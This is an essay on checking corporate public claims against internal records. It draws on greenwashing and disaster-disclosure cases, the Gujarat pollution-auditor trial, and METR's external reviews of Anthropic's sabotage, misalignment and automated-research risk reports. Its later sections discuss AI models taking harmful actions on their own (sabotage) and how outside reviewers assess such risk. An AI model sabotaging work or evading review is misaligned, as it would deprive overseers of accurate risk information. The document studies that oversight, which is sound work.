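Suppose a lab announces that none of its test runs exceeded a danger threshold. If its logs show a run that did, the records contradict the statement. If faulty software deleted that run before anyone saw it, the statement is an error. A prediction that no model the lab builds next year will exceed the threshold is a weak forecast if nobody has analyzed the question. A Santos employee's email saying that a figure had "effectively no basis" was evidence of a weak forecast, because it suggested that the figure lacked support, not that a different figure was correct.

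The definition does not require the speaker to have seen the record. In a large company, one team may know something that another team is publicly denying. The statement misleads readers whether or not the speaker knew about the record, though that knowledge affects the penalty.

### DWS

In December 2019 the American arm of DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset manager, paid an investment magazine to publish an interview titled "When ESG is in your DNA" (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). In it, a senior executive described the firm's ESG Engine, a tool that graded thousands of issuers from A to F, and claimed that "every" DWS investment team used it to make investment decisions. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), the firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version still said "every". Nobody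 at the firm noticed, and in January 2020 the marketing department sent the article to clients.

A larger problem concerned the firm's ESG policy, which had been on its US website since 2019. The policy required analysts to build material ESG factors into their valuations, recommendations and research reports. Some senior portfolio managers had not heard of it or were unsure whether it applied to them. In late 2020 staff checked a sample of that year's research notes and found that only about 54% of notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. The firm left both the policy and the article online and did not revise what it told prospective clients.

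An analyst can consider ESG factors without writing about them, so the sample did not prove that half the analysts had ignored the policy. The SEC allowed for this and found that senior managers "could not actually know" whether analysts were following the policy consistently, because nobody had a reliable way to check. A company that describes its current practice can therefore get into trouble with regulators merely because it has no records to support the description.

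DWS's American arm paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC needed to show only negligence. In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC had found no intent to defraud and no misstatements in its financial disclosures or fund prospectuses.

The case became public through Desiree Fixler, DWS's sustainability chief. According to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023), the firm apparently fired her after she contested statements about ESG in its annual report, and the *Wall Street Journal* published her allegations.

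German police and regulators raided DWS and Deutsche Bank in 2022. IPE, a pensions and investment publication, reported that prosecutors at the time suspected DWS of considering ESG factors in only a minority of its investments, contrary to its fund prospectuses. The case ended in April 2025 with a €25 million fine for a "negligent infringement" involving marketing, documentation and controls. According to Banking Dive, the prosecutors objected to claims that DWS was an "ESG leader" and that ESG was an integral part of its DNA. Those slogans are much vaguer than a claim about what every team does, but they still cost the company more than the American case. Greenpeace called the fine Germany's highest ever for overstating a product's sustainability, according to Courthouse News' *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined $27 million for 'greenwashing'* (2025).

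### Vanguard, Mercer and Active Super

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has won penalties against three fund companies whose portfolios did not match their marketing.

Vanguard's Australian company launched an "ethically conscious" bond fund in August 2018. In a media release, a video interview and a presentation, it conveyed that every security in the fund had passed an ethical screen. When the company corrected its disclosures in February 2021, about 74% of the fund by value had not been screened. The fund held bonds from at least 12 issuers that broke its criteria.

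Emails quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024) show that Vanguard staff had been told about the limits of the fund's screening before the media release. On July 31, 2018, a month before the release, the firm that did the screening told a senior Vanguard manager that it did not screen government bonds or securitized debt. On August 21, an industry association that certifies ethical funds sent Vanguard a report on its application. In it, the association answered "no" to the question of whether the fund's disclosure document accurately described its strategy, because the screen covered only about 15–16% of the fund.

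A Vanguard analyst replied that the screen covered 48%, which was also wrong. In October the senior manager asked Bloomberg, which ran the underlying index, to correct a fact sheet that wrongly suggested government bonds were screened. Two months later the same manager gave the misleading interview and presentation.

Justice O'Bryan found that Vanguard had made the claims in the media release, interview and presentation with reckless disregard for their accuracy. He judged the formal disclosure documents and the website less harshly. There, Vanguard claimed only that the fund screened securities issued by *companies*, which was closer to the truth, although the screen generally missed private companies. Also, the team mainly responsible for keeping those documents accurate was not the one that knew most about the index.

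None of the employees who created or promoted the fund testified, and the judge inferred that their evidence would not have helped Vanguard on whether it had been reckless. (The judge in the Santos case declined to draw a similar inference from its chief executive's silence.)

Vanguard reported itself to ASIC after its head of risk learned of the inaccuracies. It admitted most of the allegations and won the one point it disputed. ASIC asked for A$21.6 million, Vanguard suggested A$9 million to A$11.25 million, and the court imposed A$12.9 million. The penalty was almost four times the revenue Vanguard earned from the fund between 2018 and 2022, and the fund lost money every year.

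Mercer runs a large Australian retirement fund. From November 2021 it advertised seven "Sustainable Plus" investment options, and a manager promised in a video that they "will not invest in alcohol, gambling and carbon intensive fossil fuels". Six of the seven options did invest in these industries. Across the options, Mercer held shares in 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024).

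Mercer's lawyers and its risk and compliance staff had reviewed the video and the draft web pages without raising concerns. The company had checklists for such reviews but could not find a completed one for any of the disputed statements.

Market Forces, an environmental campaign group, exposed the problem in July 2022 by comparing the claims with Mercer's holdings. Mercer promptly deleted the words about fossil fuels from one web page but left them on another until March 2023. It later admitted the breaches and paid A$11.3 million.

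Part of Mercer's claim was about the future, since it said that the options *would* exclude these companies. Evidence of Mercer's current practice was enough for the court to hold that it had no reasonable grounds for this, because its investment policies allowed such holdings and it already had them.

Active Super, another retirement fund, contested the case against it. It had published a diagram sorting possible investments into "Yes", "Yes, But" and "No Way", with gambling under "No Way". It also claimed to have eliminated investments in coal mining, oil tar sands and, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia. But it held investments in all four categories, including the casino operator SkyCity, Whitehaven Coal, Shell and Gazprom. ASIC obtained the documents during an investigation in 2023.

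The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd* (2024) describes how the fund Active Super bought shares in PointsBet, a betting company, in June 2020. The fund's outside data provider left PointsBet out of that year's report on restricted companies, for reasons nobody explained. The provider's next report, in July 2021, identified PointsBet as earning up to 100% of its revenue from gambling. An analyst at the fund took three weeks to review the data, a committee approved the change in September, and the fund sold the shares on December 23.

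The fund's lawyers argued that a policy elsewhere on the website qualified the claims, and that shares held through pooled funds didn't count. They also argued that Active Super had cancelled out some of its exposure by borrowing and selling shares in the restricted companies. Justice O'Callaghan rejected all three arguments. He took "No Way" literally, and said that ordinary readers given the explanation about borrowed shares "would have been left scratching their heads".

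In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered the fund to pay A$10.5 million. According to the judgment, insurance would cover this, although the payout could create a tax bill for the fund's members. Insurance weakens the deterrent, but it also spares the members, who had been misled, from funding the payment.

### Keurig

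Keurig, which makes single-serve coffee pods, told investors in its annual reports for 2019 and 2020 that it had "conducted extensive testing with municipal recycling facilities" to validate that the pods "can be effectively recycled". Keurig had in fact put tracking chips in pods and followed them through recycling plants, where the machinery usually sorted them correctly.

But two recycling companies that took part told Keurig that collecting the pods from households made no financial sense, and that they did not currently intend to accept them. Together the two companies operated more than a third of American recycling facilities. The SEC's *In the Matter of Keurig Dr Pepper Inc* (2024) found the annual reports incomplete, and therefore inaccurate, because Keurig had left out this feedback. The company paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The order does not explain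 how the SEC learned of the recyclers' comments.

Keurig's is a harder case than Mercer's. "Can be effectively recycled" could mean that a plant is technically able to sort a pod, which the tests supported, but many readers would take it to mean that a pod they put in the bin has a good chance of being recycled. BCLP's *SEC roasts Keurig for claims regarding recycling of K-Cup pods* (2024) notes that one SEC commissioner dissented strongly. The law firm Weil points out that the SEC did not directly allege fraud or even negligence. The SEC relied on a rule that annual reports must be complete and accurate, which a company can break without being careless. Keurig had separately agreed in 2022 to pay consumers $10 million.

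A lab could make the same mistake by reporting that outside experts had tested its model while omitting what the experts concluded.

### ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil is the best-known example of a company whose scientists and executives gave the public different impressions of a serious risk. Reporters revealed many of the relevant internal documents in 2015. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes later measured how accurate the scientists' predictions had been in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023).

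Supran and colleagues collected the warming projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, and had a "skill score" of 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast. The company's scientists also rejected the possibility of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

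In 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

By 1999, the company's own scientists had used climate models for two decades, published some of the results, and found them informative enough to report to managers. An executive could honestly have emphasized how uncertain the models were, but "sheer speculation" was much harder to reconcile with the company's own research. The projections proved strikingly accurate, but the contradiction does not depend on that, because nobody in 1999 could compare a forecast with temperatures in 2020.

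ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It quoted a New York judge who had praised its employees' rigor after a 2019 trial, but that trial was about carbon costs, not the company's statements on climate science.

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018 for misleading investors about how it prepared for climate regulation. The company had told investors that it planned for a "proxy cost" of carbon that could reach about $80 a ton in wealthy countries by 2040. The state showed that planners had often used lower costs when evaluating particular projects, and argued that the company was keeping two sets of books.

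ExxonMobil answered that it used the proxy cost to estimate how all kinds of climate policy would affect world energy demand, and the lower numbers to estimate the taxes and fees that a given project would have to pay. Justice Barry Ostrager accepted this explanation and dismissed the case in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The attorney general had dropped the claims that required proof of intent, but the state still lost under a law that did not require it. Ostrager added that he was deciding a securities case and was not excusing the company's contribution to climate change.

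The two numbers served different purposes, which explained the apparent contradiction. An outsider who finds two different probabilities of the same disaster in a lab's files would likewise have to ask what each one was for, because one might be the staff's best estimate and the other a deliberately pessimistic figure for planning.

### BP and Boeing

Two cases from outside greenwashing concern disasters that were already under way.

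The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people, and oil escaped from BP's well for almost three months. BP told investors that the flow was up to 5,000 barrels a day, a figure government scientists had also used early on. According to the SEC's 2012 complaint, BP had internal data suggesting that the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day. Its executives nevertheless stood by the lower figure and called outsiders' higher estimates scaremongering. A government task force later put the flow at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, more than 10 times BP's public figure.

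BP's highest internal figure was therefore also wrong, by more than a factor of two. BP did not know the true rate, but it had a wide range of estimates. Most of that range was far above 5,000, and the company told the public only about the bottom. Internal estimates of catastrophic AI risk will usually be uncertain too, and an AI company can mislead people about that uncertainty without knowing the right answer.

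Within weeks, outside scientists who had watched video of the leak showed that BP's public estimate of the flow rate was probably too low, but it took government investigations to establish what BP had known. BP paid the SEC $525 million. In a separate $4 billion criminal settlement, which also covered the 11 deaths, it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the flow rate. In 2015, a jury acquitted David Rainey, the executive charged over the estimates.

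Boeing's case began with the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. According to the SEC's 2022 orders, an internal review soon concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing began to redesign it. In a statement in late November, Boeing drew attention to possible mistakes by pilots and maintenance staff and assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It did not mention the review's conclusion.

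In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The following month Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, denied any gap in the process by which regulators had certified MCAS. By then, the SEC found, he knew of documents suggesting that Boeing had not told the aviation regulator key facts about the system. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. In an earlier criminal settlement, worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing had accepted responsibility for two of its pilots deceiving the regulator. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

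Anyone who flew on a 737 MAX between the two crashes could have used the missing information, and a penalty three years later came too late to help them.

### Are contradicted claims punished more often?

These cases suggest that authorities punish claims that a company's records contradict, but seldom punish doubtful predictions. Counting the cases would be a poor test of this hypothesis, because regulators mostly publish orders when they have won or settled. The count would miss contradictions that nobody discovered or that a regulator quietly dropped.

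The broader statistics help only a little. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics tracks "climate-washing" cases, which challenge misleading claims about the climate. It counted fewer than 10 new cases in 2020 and 26 in 2022 (Insurance Journal, 2023), and its 2024 report counted 47 for 2023. The report also found that 77 of roughly 140 cases since 2016 had concluded, and that claimants had won 54 of those (70%).

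Euronews (2025) reported that alleging climate-washing remained one of the most common strategies in lawsuits against companies in 2024, and that cases against companies seemed to succeed more often than other climate cases. There were 249 climate cases of all kinds in 2025, including those against governments, according to the Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Global trends in climate change litigation* (2026).

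Campaigners and regulators choose cases they expect to win, and the 70% success rate leaves out cases still in progress, so it doesn't measure the share of misleading claims that are punished. The rate also combines false statements about the present with weak promises about the future, and the hypothesis depends on the distinction between them.

Looking for counterexamples is more informative. Some contradicted claims went unpunished:

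- **ExxonMobil's statements on climate science.** By the time Supran and colleagues published their comparison, no court had penalized the company for the contrast, more than 20 years after Raymond's remark.
- **"Zero-emissions" hydrogen.** Santos won although its own engineering study predicted large emissions, because the judge thought readers would understand the phrase to include carbon credits.
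- **Individual employees.** Juries acquitted both the BP executive and the Boeing pilot, although their employers paid heavily for related conduct.

Companies have also been punished for predictions, as Mercer was for a promise about its future investments. A French court ruled against TotalEnergies over its stated ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. But in both cases the prediction conflicted with what the company was already doing. Mercer owned the shares it promised to exclude, and TotalEnergies was expanding its oil and gas production. KLM lost partly because it exaggerated the current benefits of its environmental measures.

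The hypothesis therefore needs two changes. First, a contrary record leads to punishment only if it concerns the same thing as the public statement, as readers understood it. New York and the critics of Santos both failed on this point. Second, a prediction becomes much riskier for a company when the company's current conduct contradicts it. Authorities seldom punish a prediction that merely has thin support, like Santos's plan for 2040. Companies that missed or silently dropped their 2020 emissions targets faced few consequences, even in the press.

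A regulator can challenge a claim more easily when a company's own records contradict it than when it is a forecast based on weak evidence. With a contradicted claim, the regulator can often win by presenting the claim alongside the record, and under several of these laws it does not have to prove intent. To challenge a weak forecast, it must persuade a judge that no reasonable person would have relied on the company's evidence, while the company presents experts who did.

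Checking public statements against company records gives labs an incentive not to ask their staff to estimate risks, since an estimate could contradict those statements. The DWS case offers a partial remedy, because the SEC treated the lack of any reliable check as part of the violation.

### Would assurance have found the records?

The disputed statements appeared in a paid magazine article, videos, web pages, fund documents, press releases and the narrative parts of official filings. Companies do not normally buy assurance on any of these. Keurig's annual reports contained audited financial statements, but a financial auditor does not give an opinion on whether coffee pods are recyclable.

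If providers had examined the statements, they would probably have found some of the contrary records easily and missed others. The ratings in this table are judgments because nobody carried out the engagements.

| Statement | Contrary record | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS: every team uses the tool | Marketing reviewers' correction; research notes | Probably finds it | Almost certainly finds it |
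| Vanguard: all securities screened | Index rules; emails from outside firms | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Mercer: no alcohol, gambling or carbon-intensive fuels | Lists of holdings; investment policies | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Active Super: no gambling | Holdings; data provider's 2021 report | Perhaps | Probably |
| Keurig: pods can be effectively recycled | Feedback from two recyclers | Perhaps | Probably |
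| BP: up to 5,000 barrels a day | Engineers' estimates | Not in time | Not in time |
| Boeing: the plane is safe | Internal safety review | Not in time | Only with access already in place |

The contradiction at DWS would have been easy to find because a provider testing the policy would naturally have read some research notes. If 54% of the notes on shares mentioned ESG criteria, the chance that five chosen at random all did is 0.54^5, or about 5%. The provider would therefore have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one that didn't, which would have been a good reason to read more.

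An assurance provider that relied on Active Super's 2020 list of restricted companies would have missed the fund's holding in PointsBet that year, because the list omitted it. To find it, the provider would have needed to examine the holdings independently and recognise that PointsBet was a betting company. A lab's provider would run the same risk if it checked incidents only against the lab's own list.

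The provider's findings about Keurig would have depended largely on whom it asked. Keurig's staff could truthfully have described successful sorting tests, while the recyclers would probably have said that they did not want the pods. Asking outside parties directly is an ordinary audit technique, and a provider giving reasonable assurance would have had good reason to use it here.

Mercer had promised that the options "will not invest" in these industries, so readers who care about that promise may object to any investment at all, even though many of the forbidden holdings were worth only tens or hundreds of dollars. An assurance provider used to financial thresholds might have dismissed these holdings as immaterial. The more absolute a claim is, the smaller the exception that can make it misleading. A provider checking a lab's claim that a model *never* helps with weapons would have to treat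 a single case of such help as material.

The table omits ExxonMobil's remarks about climate models because an assurance provider would have had no clear criteria for judging them. The provider could have told executives that the company's own scientists disagreed, but it could not easily have concluded that calling the models "unproven" was a misstatement.

Ordinary assurance would have been too slow for the BP and Boeing statements. A company facing a disaster speaks within hours or days, and a provider hired afterwards needs weeks just to learn how the company works. A provider that already had access to the engineers' estimates or the safety review could have objected much sooner, if the company had agreed to show it emergency statements.

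A company may leave a misleading claim in place even after a reviewer finds the record that contradicts it. The association that reviewed Vanguard's fund identified the main problem in the month of the launch and recommended that the company change its disclosure, but the misleading claims stayed in place for another two and a half years. The association was right about the problem, unlike the certificates for a dam owned by the mining company Vale, but investors could not act on its warning because nobody had published it.

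## Who checks, who pays and what they may see

Assurance providers need access to see records that contradict a company's claims, competence to understand them and independence to report them. If any one of these is missing, a check can fail and a warning may not be published.

### Independence, competence and access

An assurance provider is independent if it has no stake in the result and no tie to the company that could sway its judgment. Fees are the obvious tie, but a friendship, the hope of a job or a past role in preparing the statement can also sway it. A provider is competent if it knows the subject and how to gather and weigh evidence. It has access if it can see, test and ask about everything its conclusion depends on, including material the company would rather not show.

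Suppose a lab states that outside experts tried 300 times to get instructions for a biological weapon from its model and never succeeded. In fact they succeeded four times, but the lab's grading software marked those four answers as harmless. Three invented firms check the statement, and all of them approve it:

- A firm of biologists reads every transcript and finds the four answers. The lab supplies most of the firm's income, so it accepts the lab's explanation that they were borderline.
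- A large accounting firm with no other business from the lab also reads every transcript, but nobody on its team can tell a usable protocol from a useless one.
- A group of university biologists takes no money and would have recognized the four answers at once. The lab gives the group 200 transcripts of its own choosing, and the four are not among them.

If a provider has a 90% chance of seeing a misstatement, a 90% chance of recognizing one it sees and a 90% chance of reporting one it recognizes, it will report about 73% of misstatements (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If dependence on the client cuts the last figure to 30%, it will report only about 24%, even with equally skilled staff. If a fifth of claims are misstated, this drop in reporting raises the chance that a clean report is wrong from about 6% to about 16%.

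### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned a dam near Brumadinho in southeastern Brazil. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left from processing iron ore. Vale had stopped adding waste in 2016 but still needed engineers to declare regularly that the dam was stable.

Engineers describe stability with a factor of safety, which is the strength of a structure divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. The main danger at Brumadinho was liquefaction, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again in September.

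In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues by email that the dam might not pass, and that Vale would, as always, press them on whether they would sign. Brazilian prosecutors later alleged that Vale had replaced a firm unwilling to certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD was earning consulting fees from Vale at the same time.

The dam collapsed at lunchtime on January 25, 2019. The mud buried the mine's canteen and offices and killed 270 people. A panel of engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers attributed the collapse to liquefaction and found that the monitoring instruments had shown no signs of distress beforehand. TÜV SÜD's 2018 calculation was therefore one of the best warnings available.

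In April 2022 the SEC sued Vale in New York, alleging that it had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and misled investors in its sustainability disclosures. Vale had claimed in these disclosures that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams were certified as stable. The certificates existed, but the SEC alleged that Vale knew the dam fell short of international standards. Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, without admitting or denying the claims. In 2021 it had agreed to pay the state of Minas Gerais about $7 billion in compensation.

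In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, where prosecutors refiled the charges in 2023. In March 2024 an appeals court halted the case against Vale's former chief executive, and prosecutors appealed. Relatives of one victim and the town of Brumadinho also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where a court held a hearing in September 2021. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

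TÜV SÜD's engineers had enough access and competence to produce the figure of 1.09. If the prosecutors are right, the firm lacked the independence to act on it. Investors were independent but saw only the word "certified", not the number behind it. If Vale had published 1.09 beside the recommended 1.3, any engineer could have objected. A lab that publishes only an outside reviewer's conclusion leaves its readers in the same position as those investors.

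### The Gujarat experiment

One scandal cannot show how common such pressure is or whether changing who pays would help. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined both questions in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

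The rules already contained safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

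The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

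Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When the colleges measured the same pollutant at the same plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

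The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, as auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

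Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

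Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses began in the second year, which is some evidence of their effect. But the researchers did not randomize that change, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

#### What it means for judgments about risk

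The trial is good evidence that auditors who depend on the client may misreport what their instruments show. It is weaker evidence about experts who must form a judgment. An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a false number could usually have known the right one, but a specialist rating the chance of an AI catastrophe may lean toward the client's view without noticing. Nobody can check that rating by going back to measure the true probability.

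Accuracy bonuses could even do harm here. The only check on a rating of "very low" would be a second expert's rating, so paying the first expert to match it would reward guessing what other experts think. A lab's assurance system could copy the Gujarat method for repeatable measurements, such as test scores, incident counts and the share of attacks a safeguard blocks. It could also pay a flat rate for judgment, so that an expert earns the same whether the conclusion is alarming or reassuring.

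Random assignment would also be harder to use for AI labs, because very few organizations could competently review a leading lab's claims about catastrophic risk. In the study, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year, and most of them could have done each other's jobs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is the most prominent of them. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work. It had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and under secrecy agreements it had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs.

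Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are much closer to assurance, because METR examines a statement the company has made and publishes a conclusion. The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and continued with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Both concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR then reviewed sections of Anthropic's broader risk reports. The terms changed from one review to the next:

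| Review | Non-public evidence METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, written answers, interview with one employee | Review before publication; no changes |
| March 2026: sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Right of veto; METR reworded one minor point |
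| May 2026: automated research | Supplement on the staff survey and internal monitoring, an internal review | Right of veto; no redactions |
| October 2026: misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Right to veto or redact; no redactions |
| November 2026: automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Right to redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

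#### What METR could see

For the October 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not withheld anything essential about the model's abilities. Anthropic first answered that one feature of the model's training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report. Follow-up questions should work this way, but METR needed to know enough about the training to ask them.

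METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. A provider giving reasonable assurance would want to interview many more people and choose most of them itself.

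The survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research shows how much the underlying records can matter. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

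METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct exchange than in a survey. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. An assurance provider would normally ask for the messages themselves, and might also contact a few of the 11 people who had given the reassuring answer the first time.

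METR got far more for its work in November, and the comparison between Anthropic's public and private reports mattered. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but outsiders could not have known from it how close the figure was to two.

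#### What readers could see

In the March review, METR assessed five redactions that Anthropic made to its own report. Anthropic labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also found that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that the redactions hid little that the public needed. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

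Redaction was a much bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, particularly for anyone worried about a race, but it also means that outsiders could check less of METR's reasoning as METR's access improved. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

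Financial auditors work under similar secrecy, and few investors see their working papers. Investors can accept this because inspectors examine samples of those papers and can punish an auditor for poor work, but no comparable inspector examines METR's working papers.

A right to veto publication is worse than a right to redact, because the public might see only the reviews that a company likes. Anthropic let METR disclose that reviews were under way, so a missing review would have attracted attention. METR also said in the spring that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions, and the terms it described in November did that.

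#### Disagreements and conclusions

METR has been more open about corrections than an ordinary assurance provider has to be. In May it published two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the report as received and one that allowed for expected corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. For the October 2025 review, it disclosed that an earlier draft had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version, so readers can see that the review changed the report. Assurance providers in other fields could usefully do the same.

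METR goes further than an accountant would, because it states a view on the danger itself as well as on how the company prepared its statement. In March, for instance, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

METR's own wording reflects the lack of an agreed standard for such ratings. In the summary of its October 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk from two Claude models was "low", but in the body it called the risk from one of them "very low". If the two labels are meant to differ, a reader cannot tell which one METR endorsed for that model.

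In May, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about automated research but rated itself "uncertain" on whether the company's main argument was enough to support it. If the criteria required the company to publish adequate support, an assurance report would probably have to give a qualified conclusion. Without that qualification, a casual reader could think METR simply agreed.

#### Money and other ties

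METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donors, refuses donations from employees of the leading labs and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the labs, and it tests new Claude models under what it calls an unpaid agreement.

This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, and a lab that pays nothing can still decline to share its next report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the blogger thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic therefore largely decided who reviewed its claims and what they saw.

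The company's influence is greater in the short summaries that METR writes for Anthropic's model reports. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, METR had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. An assurance provider would correct factual errors that a client pointed out, but it would not let the client edit its conclusion.

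For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported observations from September 23 and referred readers to its later assessment, which used much more internal information. Someone who read only the model report would have seen METR's less informed view.

### Other labs and the EU Code

Other labs have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information about how they used them. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI had earlier completed a list of assurances for GPT-5, like the one METR later gave Anthropic.

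The pilot was a direct engagement, because METR did the measuring instead of checking a company's statement. This kind of engagement can reveal a danger that no company has mentioned, but it does not test whether each company's claims match its files. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of a single model at release, partly because the most capable models may be in use inside a company well before the public gets them.

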